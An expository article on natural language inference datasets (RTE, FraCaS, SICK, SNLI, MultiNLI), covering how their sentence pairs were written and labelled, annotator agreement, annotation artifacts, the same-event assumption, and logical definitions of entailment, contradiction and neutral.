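# Natural language inference as a test of machine reasoning: how the writing and labelling of examples shape what accuracy measures

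## The task and why it became a test of understanding

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A person or program reads a *premise*, a sentence or passage to take as given, and a *hypothesis*, a sentence to judge against it. The reader then labels the pair *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, or *neutral* if the premise leaves it open. Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds programs to handle human language, have used such problems since the 1990s to measure what their programs understand. For about a decade, the large NLI datasets were a standard test of machine reasoning.

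The linguist Christopher Potts, in *Natural Language Inference*, a set of lecture slides from Stanford University, gives a one-line pair for each label:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A turtle danced. | A turtle moved. | entailment |
| Every reptile danced. | A turtle ate. | neutral |
| Some turtles walk. | No turtles move. | contradiction |

Entailment depends on the order of the sentences. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved", but the reverse pair is neutral, since a turtle that moved may only have crawled.

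To score a program, dataset builders need a correct answer for every pair. They usually ask several people to label each pair and take the majority's choice as the correct answer, called the *gold label*. *Accuracy* is the share of test pairs on which the program's label matches the gold label. It should be compared with a baseline that depends on the dataset. Random guessing gets about 33% of the pairs right if the three labels are equally common, and about 50% if there are only two, equally common labels. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) presented a dataset called SICK in which more than half the pairs are neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" scores 56.7%.

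### Strict logic and the ordinary reader

In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis when no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Marelli and colleagues defined their labels similarly. A pair is an entailment if the hypothesis cannot be false when the premise is true, a contradiction if the hypothesis is always false when the premise is true, and neutral if the hypothesis could be either true or false. Likelihood does not affect the label, so a pair is neutral even if the hypothesis is true in 99 out of 100 cases where the premise is true.

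Much of the work on NLI has followed a looser standard, which Potts sums up as commonsense reasoning rather than strict logic. Its best-known statement comes from Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised a competition on the task and described it in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005). For them, a text entails a hypothesis if people reading the text would typically infer the hypothesis from it, using ordinary background knowledge. Very probable inferences count as true. In one of their pairs, the premise mentions a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 "that killed" a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. As the organisers pointed out, he could in theory have been badly wounded in the shooting and died of it in 1994, so the hypothesis does not strictly follow. They still labelled the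 pair as an entailment, because the context seems to imply that he died in 1993.

This definition suits practical programs, because people who ask a search engine a question rarely want only answers that follow with certainty. But it leaves annotators to judge where "very probable" ends and "merely likely" begins. Dagan and his co-organisers dealt with this by telling annotators to avoid vague cases, discarding the roughly 20% of pairs on which two judges disagreed, and then removing about another 13% that looked controversial. Later datasets were too large to filter this way, and researchers came to dispute what their three labels mean.

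### From linguists' problems to half a million pairs

FraCaS, a European research project on the semantics of natural language, produced an early collection of inference problems. *Using the Framework* (Cooper, Crouch and colleagues, 1996) presented it as a list of short premises, each followed by a question and its answer. Bill MacCartney later rewrote the questions as declarative hypotheses in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set* and counted 346 problems. The answer is "yes" in 180 of them, "don't know" in 94 and "no" in 31, and most of the rest have qualified answers such as "Yes, on one reading". The problems cover English grammar topic by topic, including quantifiers (words such as "every", "few" and "no"), plurals, comparatives and tense.

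Two of them show the kind of knowledge the linguists were looking for. "Some delegates finished the survey on time" implies that some delegates finished the survey. "No delegate finished the report on time" does not imply that no delegate finished the report, because somebody may have finished it late. Both hypotheses drop the words "on time" and keep nearly everything else, so counting shared words cannot distinguish the two problems. A program has to account for how "some" and "no" affect the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

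Cooper and colleagues insisted on including inferences that fail. They wrote that a suite of only valid inferences would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating", because a program could pass it by always agreeing. They also thought that solving a two-line problem in isolation, like those in their suite, should perhaps not count for much, and that confirming or rejecting the same inference from a substantial stretch of text was a different task.

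The Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges moved the task from constructed sentences to news text. They began in 2005 with a competition that Dagan and his colleagues ran for the European research network PASCAL. Annotators collected pairs of texts to match the successes and failures of seven applications, including question answering, information retrieval and machine translation. The first challenge had 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing, with only two labels, true and false. Sixteen groups entered systems, and accuracies lay between 50% and 60%. Five of the systems used logical provers, but more sophisticated methods improved accuracy little. A simple program that measured only the word overlap between the two texts reached 56.8%, while the best runs that answered every test pair reached 58.6%. Another participating group examined the test pairs by hand and estimated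 that perfect knowledge of syntax would settle 37% of them, and syntax plus a thesaurus 49%.

*The third PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and Dagan, 2006) describes a pilot task that separated contradictions from cases in which the answer is unknown, which the two-label format had grouped together. By the seventh round, thirteen teams were competing on tasks that included finding new information for summaries and checking the output of other systems (Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues, *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*).

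SICK, short for Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge, used more controlled examples. Marelli and colleagues wanted to test whether a program can build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words, without also needing outside facts such as who is president. They started from descriptions of photographs and videos, simplified them, and rewrote them in set ways. "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" became "A sea turtle is not hunting for fish" and "A fish is hunting for a turtle in the sea". Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, then judged about 10,000 pairs, with ten judging each pair. The best system scored 84.6% and the median system about 77%, whereas the median in each of the first five RTE challenges was between 56% and 62%.

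Some of that success had little to do with composing meanings. One team found that checking for negative words such as "not" identified 86.4% of the contradictions, because contrasting sentences were regularly produced by adding a negation. Marelli and colleagues acknowledged that such features do not contribute to "a true understanding of sentence meaning" and asked that future versions of the data control for them. So by 2014 the field had a documented case in which the way people made the examples revealed many of the answers.

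Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, needed far more data than RTE or SICK could supply. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford corpus, SNLI, with 570,152 pairs. Its premises are mostly photo captions, and crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses to fit given labels. Captions describe concrete, visible scenes, so time, belief and possibility hardly come up in them. To cover such topics, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including telephone calls, travel guides, fiction and government documents. MultiNLI then became one of the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark that scores a single model on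 a range of language tasks, so developers who wanted to show that a new model was good at language in general had to report an NLI score.

### The case for the benchmark

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini proposed entailment as "a suitable generic task for evaluating and comparing applied semantic inference models" because different applications need the same judgement. A program that answers "What does Peugeot manufacture?" has to recognise that a text about a visit to "Peugeot's newly renovated car factory" supports the answer "cars". A program that summarises several articles has to detect and leave out sentences that follow from the others. A correct translation and a reference translation should entail each other. Four years later, *Recognizing textual entailment* (Dagan and Magnini, 2009) described entailment as "a generic core problem in natural language understanding".

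For linguists such as Cooper and colleagues, the ability to draw inferences is part of understanding meaning as well as a sign of it, so they called inference tasks "the best way of testing an NLP system's semantic capacity". Marelli and colleagues supplied a reason, starting from the old philosophical idea that to understand a sentence is to know when it is true. A reader who knows exactly which situations make each of two sentences true can work out the label. The pair is an entailment if every situation that fits the premise also fits the hypothesis, a contradiction if none does, and neutral if only some do. Labelling pairs correctly across a whole language would thus draw on knowledge of what all its sentences mean. Bowman and colleagues made the broadest claim, that "nearly all questions about meaningfulness in language" can be reduced to entailment and contradiction in context, which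 made NLI "an ideal testing ground for theories of semantic representation".

Williams and colleagues added that NLI has a practical advantage over translation. A translation program can fail because it misunderstood the original or because it writes bad French, and its score does not show which. An NLI program only has to choose among three labels, which is easy once it understands the sentences. To choose well, it must still handle quantifiers, tense, belief, ambiguity and what pronouns refer to. *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017), which reports a competition on MultiNLI, held that success requires "nearly the full complexity of natural language understanding". The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made the strongest claim, quoted in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018): "solving [NLI] perfectly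 entails human level understanding of language".

Goldberg's remark is plausible, but it concerns perfect performance on the task in general, with any premise and any hypothesis. A published score is a figure well short of 100% on one finite collection of pairs, which particular people wrote in a particular way. Inferring understanding from that score requires assuming that no easier method would produce the right labels for those pairs, which the argument from truth conditions does not establish. On a related point, Dagan and his co-organisers warned that results on their data did not directly predict how well a system would do in any one application, because annotators had picked the pairs and nobody knew how common each type was in real use.

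### The early record

Scores on SNLI started high and rose fast. In the paper that introduced the corpus, the best of Bowman and colleagues' models got 78.2% of the test pairs right, where chance was about 33%. It was a simple classifier that used the difference in length between the two sentences, their overlap in words, the words and two-word sequences in the hypothesis, and pairings of words across the two sentences. It did not analyse grammar or work out which parts of the two sentences corresponded, and Bowman and colleagues were surprised that it did so well. A neural network that processed the words in order got 77.6%, and another that added up numerical representations of the words, ignoring their order, got 75.3%.

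All of these models wrongly judged that "A man wearing padded arm protection is being bitten by a German shepherd dog" entails "A man bit a dog". They also wrongly accepted "A girl can't stand the ocean" as following from a premise about a young girl throwing sand toward the ocean, presumably because "throws" and "can't stand" appear in similar contexts. In a version of the classifier with very little training, Bowman and colleagues found that the most heavily weighted clues included associations such as "playing" with "outside". That association is a reasonable guess for photo captions, most of which describe outdoor scenes, but playing does not entail being outside.

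A few months later the record stood at 86.1%, and the share of wrong answers had fallen by more than a third. In a January 2016 blog post, *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, Bowman credited the record to Shuohang Wang and Jing Jiang of Singapore Management University. Their network used attention, a technique that lets a model match individual words of the hypothesis with words of the premise. By 2018, according to Poliak and colleagues, the best figure was 89.3%. Williams and colleagues had judged in 2017 that the top models were within a few points of human accuracy on SNLI, and gave this as one reason for building a harder dataset, MultiNLI. A type of network that scored 86.7% on SNLI reached only about 72% on MultiNLI when they trained it for that dataset.

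In the SNLI paper, Bowman and colleagues also tested their word-order network, trained on SNLI alone, on SICK, another dataset whose sentences describe everyday scenes. It scored 46.7%, ten points worse than answering "neutral" every time. It labelled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral, and the researchers suspected that the cause was small differences in how the two projects had explained the task to their workers. After further training on SICK, the same network reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for one trained only on SICK. Training on SNLI was evidently useful for the other dataset, but the standard for contradiction that the network learned from it was specific to SNLI.

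A network that scores 86.1% gives the majority's answer on about six pairs in seven. A reader who understood the sentences could do that, but a program that had learned enough habits of the people who wrote them might do it too. The score alone may therefore not show how a system reached its answers.

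## How people write the sentences and assign the labels

About 2,500 people on the crowdwork website Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, so any writing habits a program picks up from SNLI are theirs. For nearly all the premises, Bowman and colleagues used captions from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Other crowdworkers had written these captions for an earlier project. They had not taken the photos, so they wrote literal descriptions such as "A soccer game with multiple males playing" rather than personal ones such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

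### Writing a sentence to fit a label

The worker saw a caption but not its photo. The instructions were to use only the caption and general knowledge of the world, and to write three new captions for the unseen photo. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the researchers gave these examples:

| What the worker has to write | Example | Label in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| a caption that is definitely true | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
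| a caption that might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| a caption that is definitely false | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Bowman and colleagues hid the photos from the workers so that a reader could work out each label from the text alone. A worker who had seen a photo of the dogs might have written "The dogs are brown" as a definitely true caption, which nobody could have checked against the premise.

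In this procedure, the worker receives a caption and a label and writes a sentence to fit, rather than deciding how two existing sentences relate. Any sentence that fits will do, so the worker can choose one that comes easily. The program is later given the caption and the new sentence and has to predict the label.

Probability theory makes the consequence exact. Write *p* for the premise, *h* for the hypothesis and *y* for the label that the worker had to write for. Every premise gets one hypothesis of each label, so the three labels are equally likely in advance, and Bayes' rule gives

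P(*y* | *p*, *h*) = P(*h* | *p*, *y*) / [P(*h* | *p*, entailment) + P(*h* | *p*, neutral) + P(*h* | *p*, contradiction)].

The best guess is therefore the label for which workers would have been most likely to write that sentence. This depends largely on meaning, since hardly anyone who needs a false caption for the running dogs will write "There are animals outdoors". But it also depends on workers' habits. If they tend to use certain words when they need a false caption, those words are evidence for "contradiction", whatever the premise.

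The researchers knew that people who do the same small task hundreds of times fall into routines. On a page of frequently asked questions linked below the instructions, they warned workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions. They updated the page about ten times to discourage "overly regular data", according to the project slides, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues). They set no minimum length and accepted phrases as well as full sentences. Pay averaged about $0.16 a task (Bowman 2016, *Modeling Natural Language Semantics in Learned Representations*), and workers on online forums described both the pay and the work favourably. Still, people who earn a fixed sum per task have a reason to write the first short sentence that will be accepted.

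### One photo, one event

The researchers told the workers that the couch caption is false because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once. This holds only if "the pets" are the two dogs, which the researchers did not spell out. A photo could show two dogs running past a couch with two cats on it. The convention that premise and hypothesis describe the same people, things and event is called the *coreference assumption*.

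Bowman and colleagues considered whether to assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. Their example was a premise that a boat sank in the Pacific and a hypothesis that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If the sentences describe the same sinking, they contradict each other; if there were two boats, both can be true and the pair is neutral. Almost no ordinary sentences contradict each other without the same-event assumption, because two sentences can nearly always describe different events. But the assumption also makes "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today", since the two cannot plausibly describe one event.

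Photographs made the second option feel more natural, because a caption for a photo of a judge's appointment would be wrong for a photo of someone eating a sandwich. Potts later stated the resulting rule, which is that the label is contradiction if the two sentences probably describe different photos. The workers never read that rule, though they could infer something like it from the request for a false caption of "the photo". Bowman and colleagues thought this framing greatly reduced the problem of coreference but did not completely solve it.

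### Five votes and a gold label

One pair in the corpus begins with the caption "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages". A worker who needed to write a definitely true caption wrote "Two woman [sic] are holding packages". Bowman and colleagues report in the slides that four other workers then read the pair, and three chose entailment and one chose neutral. The first worker's label counted as a fifth vote, so entailment became the gold label by four votes to one, and a program that answers neutral is marked wrong.

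The researchers put about 10% of the corpus through this second stage, which they called validation. They showed validators the pairs in batches of five, with new instructions that Bowman reprints. Validators were to choose "definitely correct" if any photo that fitted the first caption would also fit the second, "definitely incorrect" if no photo that fitted the first could fit the second, and "maybe correct" otherwise. This definition is stricter than the one the writers had read and close to the logician's definition of entailment, because it refers to all possible photos. According to the slides, the resulting entailments still "aren't logically 'strict'" and depend on common-sense background assumptions.

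Some early validators guessed at random, so Bowman and colleagues deleted that work and restricted validation to about 30 trusted workers. They also labelled one batch in every 250 themselves and paid a bonus of $1 for each answer that matched theirs, up to $5 a batch. Workers earned only cents per task, so the bonus gave them a good reason to be careful, but also a reason to guess what the researchers would say.

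A label needed three of the five votes to become the gold label. Of the 56,951 pairs that the researchers validated, 58.3% had all five votes for one label. In another 32.9%, the author and two or three others agreed, so the gold label matched the author's in 91.2% of all cases. In 6.8%, the majority gave the pair a different label from the one the author wrote its hypothesis to fit. The remaining 2.0% had no majority. Bowman and colleagues kept those pairs in the published corpus but left them out of training and testing, and advised others to test only on pairs with a gold label. Published accuracies therefore exclude the pairs that divided people most evenly.

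A pair that just passes the threshold for agreement counts as much as a unanimous one. For "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella", three people chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction, so the gold label is neutral.

To measure agreement across the whole validated set, Bowman and colleagues used *Fleiss' kappa*, a statistic that discounts the agreement people would reach by chance. If *P* is the share of cases in which two annotators of the same pair choose the same label, and *P*ₑ is the share to expect if they chose at random with the same overall preferences, then

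κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. SNLI's overall kappa is 0.70. With three equally common labels, chance agreement (*P*ₑ) is one third, so observed agreement (*P*) is about 0.80, which means two annotators of the same pair agree about four times in five.

Kappa for the individual labels was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. On the same assumption, if one annotator has chosen contradiction, a second will also choose it about 85% of the time, compared with about 73% for neutral. Where one annotator chooses neutral, another may choose entailment because the hypothesis seems probable enough to count as true, or contradiction because it seems too unlikely to fit the same photo, as the two dissenters did with the fairy costume. Bowman and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly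 to the limits of crowdsourcing and partly to "the uncertainty inherent in naturalistic NLI", but judged overall agreement to be extremely high.

An individual annotator's label matched the gold label, which is the majority vote, 89.0% of the time. Even this figure is inflated, because the annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. By 2021, the best published result listed on the Stanford NLP Group's page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* was 93.1%, so the best program predicted the majority vote more reliably than the average annotator did. A program that has seen hundreds of thousands of examples can learn which label most annotators choose, while each annotator relies only on their own reading.

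The training data was checked much less. All 20,000 development and test pairs were validated, which leaves about 37,000 validated pairs among the 550,152 in the training set. The other 513,000, about 93% of the training set, have only the label the worker was writing for. If they resemble the validated pairs, a majority of five would fail to confirm that label in about one case in eleven, or about 45,000 training examples.

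### From captions to ten kinds of English

For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues kept the procedure but replaced the photo descriptions with lines from other sources, such as government reports. They therefore asked workers to write about "the situation or event in the line", giving one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. In one prompt, reproduced in an early draft of the paper, the line is about a magazine that gives annual awards to government agencies for their use of technology. The sample "might be correct" sentence is that the magazine also gives a cash prize to the best-dressed federal agent. Williams and colleagues asked workers who knew about the people or events in a line to set that knowledge aside and rely on general beliefs about the world.

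The prompt had five versions, for non-fiction, speech, fiction, fundraising letters and the official report on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The ten genres also include face-to-face conversation, articles from *Slate* magazine and short pieces about language. Five of the ten appear in the development and test sets but not in the training data, so that researchers can measure how a model does on kinds of text it has not trained on.

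In the published paper, Williams and colleagues describe an entailed hypothesis as one that is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". A contradictory one is necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true, and a neutral one is neither. The word "appropriate" presumably makes room for lines that are not plain statements of fact, such as half-finished remarks on the telephone. The workers instead read the phrase "definitely correct". A lawyer or a logician might treat "definitely" and "necessarily" as the same, but in ordinary speech people say "definitely" of things they merely feel sure about. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, gave another version of the MultiNLI task, asking whether "a reasonable person" would infer that the hypothesis must be true. They also wrote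 that "no explicit experimental research" had gone into MultiNLI's design.

The different wordings hardly affected agreement. Williams and colleagues hired 387 workers through a platform called Hybrid and had each of the 40,000 development and test pairs relabelled by four of them. All five labels, including the one from the sentence's author, matched on 58.2% of pairs. The gold label matched the author's on 92.6%, and 1.8% had no majority. Individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, ranging only from 87.1% for *Slate* to 90.1% for the letters and the 11 September report. Williams and colleagues had expected trouble, because abstract text has no photo to tie the two sentences to one scene. They were surprised that trial and error with the prompts, followed by discussion with the annotators, was enough. They took the figures as a sign that the annotators had "agreed on a single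 task definition".

The figures suggest a shared definition but cannot show which one. People who all label very probable sentences as definitely correct will agree with one another as much as people who all require certainty.

### Working without a manual

Projects that label language often give annotators a manual with definitions, rules for difficult cases and worked examples. SNLI's workers had only a few lines of instructions and the FAQ. Bowman presented this as an advantage in his 2016 blog post, writing that because non-experts had labelled the corpus without a manual, the labels reflect "the intuitive judgments of the annotators about what each sentence means".

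The argument against detailed guidelines is strongest for linguistics. A semanticist who wants to test a theory of what "some" or "most" means needs evidence that does not depend on the theory. If annotators follow rules that experts wrote for those words, the labels mainly show that the annotators can follow rules. In his dissertation, Bowman made the same complaint about RTE and SICK, whose detailed guidelines limit "their value as examples of real human language use". Williams and colleagues also had a practical objection, because they doubted that anyone could write explicit rules about coreference that an untrained annotator would easily understand.

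The workers may not have relied on their intuitions alone. The researchers revised the FAQ as they went along and paid validators to match the researchers' own labels, so some of the researchers' conventions reached the workers. There is a comparable example in the Bowman Group's *writing sentences*, an FAQ for people who write hypotheses, which comes from a later project at New York University, where Bowman had formed his own group. The researchers accept "A car driving down a dirt road" as a definitely incorrect sentence for "Two kids play in a park" because the two sentences cannot describe the same event, but they say they would prefer something more closely related. This answer also relies on the coreference assumption, though workers may not have opened it.

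Readers without a manual also settle many questions for themselves. Jiang and de Marneffe, in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and attributed some of them to guidelines that are not specific enough. Such guidelines leave open whether two phrases refer to the same thing, what time a sentence refers to, and how to label a hypothesis that is a question. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that such gaps often reflect flaws in the design of the task, which clearer instructions can repair. Real ambiguity in the sentences remains however good the instructions are.

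Nobody can tell whether an unusual label is a mistake, because the project had no manual to judge it against and collected no written explanations. One validator thought it merely possible that the two women with the to-go packages were holding packages. That person may have misread the caption, clicked the wrong button, or had a linguistically interesting reason. More recent studies collect more information. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators received a short oral briefing and written guidelines, and with each label they gave a brief rationale and rated their certainty from 1 to 6.

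Without a common standard, agreement also depends on who does the work. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, repeated the MultiNLI procedure with workers from Mechanical Turk, using news and Wikipedia sentences as premises. Individual labels matched the gold label 78.7% of the time for news and 76.4% for Wikipedia, about ten and twelve points below MultiNLI. The share of pairs with no majority rose from 1.8% in MultiNLI to 13.1% for news and 10.0% for Wikipedia. Vania and colleagues had followed the procedure strictly, so they thought the likely cause was the difference in workers, since MultiNLI's came from an organised group. The comparison is imperfect because the premises also differed and each test set had only 250 pairs. They did not try a manual either, though one might have brought their workers closer together. Still, the instructions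 alone evidently do not guarantee agreement of nearly 89%.

The labellers in that study had access to Bowman Group's *labeling news text*, which describes the task as "pretty subjective" and says that some pairs have no single right answer. The researchers asked them to use their own common sense, then treated the majority vote as the right answer.

### Settled before any training

Because writers are asked for one sentence of each type, the three labels are almost equally common. This is convenient for scoring but does not reflect how often one sentence entails or contradicts another in ordinary text. Vania and colleagues instead had a program pair up similar existing sentences and asked for labels afterwards. Only 22% to 24% of their training pairs were entailments, although they had tuned the selection to make the labels as even as possible.

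Hypotheses are also short, averaging 8.3 words in SNLI against 14.1 for premises, with punctuation marks counted as words. Bowman and colleagues observed that workers tended to write as little as they could while still making the label clear. Nobody had asked them to cover the whole caption, and all three sample sentences about the dogs leave something out. Many labels therefore depend on one detail of the premise, and the program can ignore the rest. MultiNLI premises average 22.3 words. In a sample of 8,500 MultiNLI pairs, hypotheses averaged 11 to 12.5 words, depending on the label.

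The choice of premises largely decides which parts of language the test covers. Williams and colleagues searched the development sets of both corpora for words and constructions that are hard to interpret:

| Share of pairs that contain | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| modal verbs, such as "should" | under 1% | 28% |
| verbs of belief, such as "think" | under 1% | 19% |
| comparatives or superlatives | 3% | 17% |
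| conditionals with "if" | 4% | 15% |
| negation | 5% | 31% |
| time terms, such as "today" | 19% | 36% |
| quantifiers, such as "all" or "few" | 33% | 63% |

A model could misinterpret every English modal verb and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on SNLI. Even when a pair contains one of the more common items in the table, such as "all", the label may not depend on it. Bowman checked 100 SNLI test pairs by hand and found only four in which the hypothesis replaced one quantifier with another, and all four involved other complications. Problems like those in FraCaS, where the answer depends entirely on "some" or "no", are therefore rare in SNLI.

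Bowman found that about half of the sample required everyday knowledge. In one example, the premise is "Two children, both wearing tan coats, are embracing one another" and the hypothesis is "Two kids are running down a highway". The gold label is contradiction. To reach it, a reader has to know that people who embrace face each other, that runners move in the direction they face, and that two people in an embrace cannot move in opposite directions. Bowman pointed out that the label might change to neutral if the children were only holding hands.

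## Logical analysis of the three labels

A reader who concludes that the two embracing children cannot be running down a highway must rely on facts about human bodies that neither sentence states. Researchers were already arguing about such inferences ten years before SNLI. Some wanted to define which ones count, while others thought it was enough that ordinary people accept them.

### Can everyday inference be defined?

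Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch, linguists at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), opened the debate in 2005 with "Local Textual Inference: Can It Be Defined or Circumscribed?" They used "local textual inference" to mean the conclusions a reader draws from a short stretch of text, and they sorted these inferences by what supports them. Some follow from the meanings of words, as "A turtle moved" follows from "A turtle danced". Some come from what an expression presupposes, as "Kim stopped smoking" presupposes that Kim used to smoke. Others rest on the assumption that writers choose their words helpfully, so a report that most passengers survived a crash suggests that some died. The rest draw on general knowledge of the world, a kind whose limits the linguists admitted were less clear. They argued that some of the RTE pairs fitted none of these kinds, and proposed adding pairs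 that tested each kind more directly, so that a program's mistakes would indicate the kind of knowledge it lacked.

Christopher Manning, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, replied in 2006 that this kind of inference is "hard to circumscribe, but you know it when you see it", and that NLP needs it. In *Robust Textual Inference* (2006), a talk at Stanford, he described the task as drawing conclusions from any text "as a human would", using whatever common sense that takes. His concern was practical, because no program at the time could match meanings across all subjects much better than a keyword search. Someone who searches for the effect of mobile phones on male fertility wants the article about phones and sperm counts, regardless of how a linguist would classify the link between the two phrases.

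Crouch and colleagues replied the same year with *Circumscribing is not excluding*. As the title indicates, they wanted to mark the looser inferences, not ban them. Potts still lists all three papers for students as perspectives on the task. The PARC group also built a program based on this distinction. *Precision-focused Textual Inference* (Bobrow, Condoravdi and colleagues, 2007), which all three linguists co-wrote, describes the two versions the group entered in the third RTE challenge. Both translated the sentences into an abstract representation of their meaning, but one applied a strict test for entailment and contradiction and the other a looser one.

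MacCartney, whose 2009 dissertation Manning supervised, gave an example that favours the informal view. The premise is that several airlines in a poll "saw costs grow more than expected", and the hypothesis is that some of the companies in the poll reported cost increases. An ordinary person would accept the hypothesis, although every airline might have seen its costs grow without reporting it. MacCartney also noted that people agreed on 91% to 96% of RTE pairs despite the informal definition. That range presumably applies to the pairs that remained after filtering, since the organisers' judges had disagreed on about 20% of pairs before it.

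Formal methods had done badly on the same data. The researchers Johan Bos and Katja Markert used the first RTE test set to test a program that translates English into logic. According to MacCartney, it found proofs for fewer than 4% of the pairs, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. Only half of the pairs were entailments, so even a perfect program would have proved no more than 50%. The program may also have failed because it translated a sentence badly or lacked a fact about the world, so its low score does not mean that the inferences have no definition.

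Manning's approach prevailed in the large datasets. He co-wrote the SNLI paper, and SNLI's labels came from workers with no manual or list of inference types. But people can agree on a label without agreeing on why it is right. A researcher who wants to know whether a program can handle word meaning, rather than facts about airlines, still needs the distinctions the PARC linguists drew.

### One boat or two

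A reader can apply a definition of entailment or contradiction only after deciding what the two sentences are about. Bowman and colleagues thought that earlier datasets had often left this open, so that some pairs had no single correct label. For example, "a boat sank in the Pacific" and "a boat sank in the Atlantic" can both be true if they describe different events, but not under the coreference assumption, which takes them to describe the same event.

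Without the assumption that both sentences describe the same event, a worker could contradict "A boat sank in the Pacific" only with a sweeping statement such as "No boat has ever sunk in the Pacific". One SNLI pair has the premise "A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country" and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". All five annotators labelled the pair a contradiction, but it would be neutral if the sentences could describe two different men.

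If both sentences are assumed to describe the same scene, most sentences on unrelated subjects contradict each other, as the Supreme Court appointment and the sandwich lunch do. Bowman and colleagues describe the neutral label as "semantic independence", but under this rule the most independent sentences tend to be contradictions. The neutral label applies only to sentences that might add a detail to the same scene, such as the stick that the puppies may be chasing. In fact-checking, a program that applies the same rule can treat two compatible reports as conflicting.

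Whether two phrases refer to the same person or place can also affect whether a pair is an entailment. Bowman and colleagues give the pair "A tourist visited New York" and "A tourist visited the city". The hypothesis follows if "the city" is New York, but the pair is neutral if it could be another city. "A turtle danced" entails "A turtle moved" with or without the coreference assumption, because a turtle that dances also moves. The assumption therefore turns some neutral pairs into contradictions and others into entailments, and leaves many entailments unchanged.

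Even for photo captions, the assumption is only likely to hold. Given the caption "A dog is lying in the grass", Bowman and colleagues wrote, a worker could safely take the dog to be the most prominent thing in the photo and "very likely the only dog". A false caption about that dog is meant to be "definitely" false, but this depends on there being no second dog in the photo, which is only very likely. Workers may go further and treat anything the caption omits as absent, which is called the closed-world assumption.

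### Three readings in symbols

In *Reverse-engineering NLI*, Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked which logical definitions could fit the three labels. They compared three readings, each of which treats the premise *p* and the hypothesis *h* as whole statements, without analysing the words inside them.

The simplest reading uses the "if-then" of propositional logic, the branch of logic that deals only with whole statements and whether they are true or false. There, *p* → *h* ("if *p*, then *h*") is false when *p* is true and *h* is false, and true in every other case. Some earlier papers had defined entailment as *p* → *h* and contradiction as *p* → ¬*h*, where ¬ means "not". A neutral pair would be one for which neither holds. Blanck and colleagues pointed out that no such pair exists, and the proof takes two lines:

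1. *p* → *h* is false only if *p* is true and *h* is false.
2. *p* → ¬*h* is false only if *p* is true and *h* is true.

For both to fail, *h* would have to be false and true at once.

This definition fails because it depends only on the actual situation. One example is the caption about two dogs in a field with the hypothesis that some puppies are running to catch a stick. If the animals in the photo are puppies chasing a stick, *p* → *h* is true and the pair is an entailment. If they are not, *p* → ¬*h* is true and the pair is a contradiction. The label would depend on the photo, which the workers never saw.

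A false premise causes another problem, because it makes both conditionals true. Korman, Mack and colleagues, in *Defining Textual Entailment*, give the premise "Oswego is the capital of New York" and the hypothesis "El Paso is the capital of Texas". Oswego is not the capital of New York, so on this definition the premise both entails and contradicts the hypothesis.

The other two readings use modal logic, which adds symbols for necessity and possibility. The box □ means "in every situation under consideration", and the diamond ◇ means "in at least one". The remaining symbols are ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or".

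| Reading | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | *p* → *h* | *p* → ¬*h* | ¬(*p* → *h*) ∧ ¬(*p* → ¬*h*) |
| Strict | □(*p* → *h*) | □(*p* → ¬*h*) | ◇(*p* ∧ *h*) ∧ ◇(*p* ∧ ¬*h*) |
| Possible premise | ◇*p* ∧ □(*p* → *h*) | ◇*p* ∧ □(*p* → ¬*h*) | □¬*p* ∨ [◇(*p* ∧ *h*) ∧ ◇(*p* ∧ ¬*h*)] |

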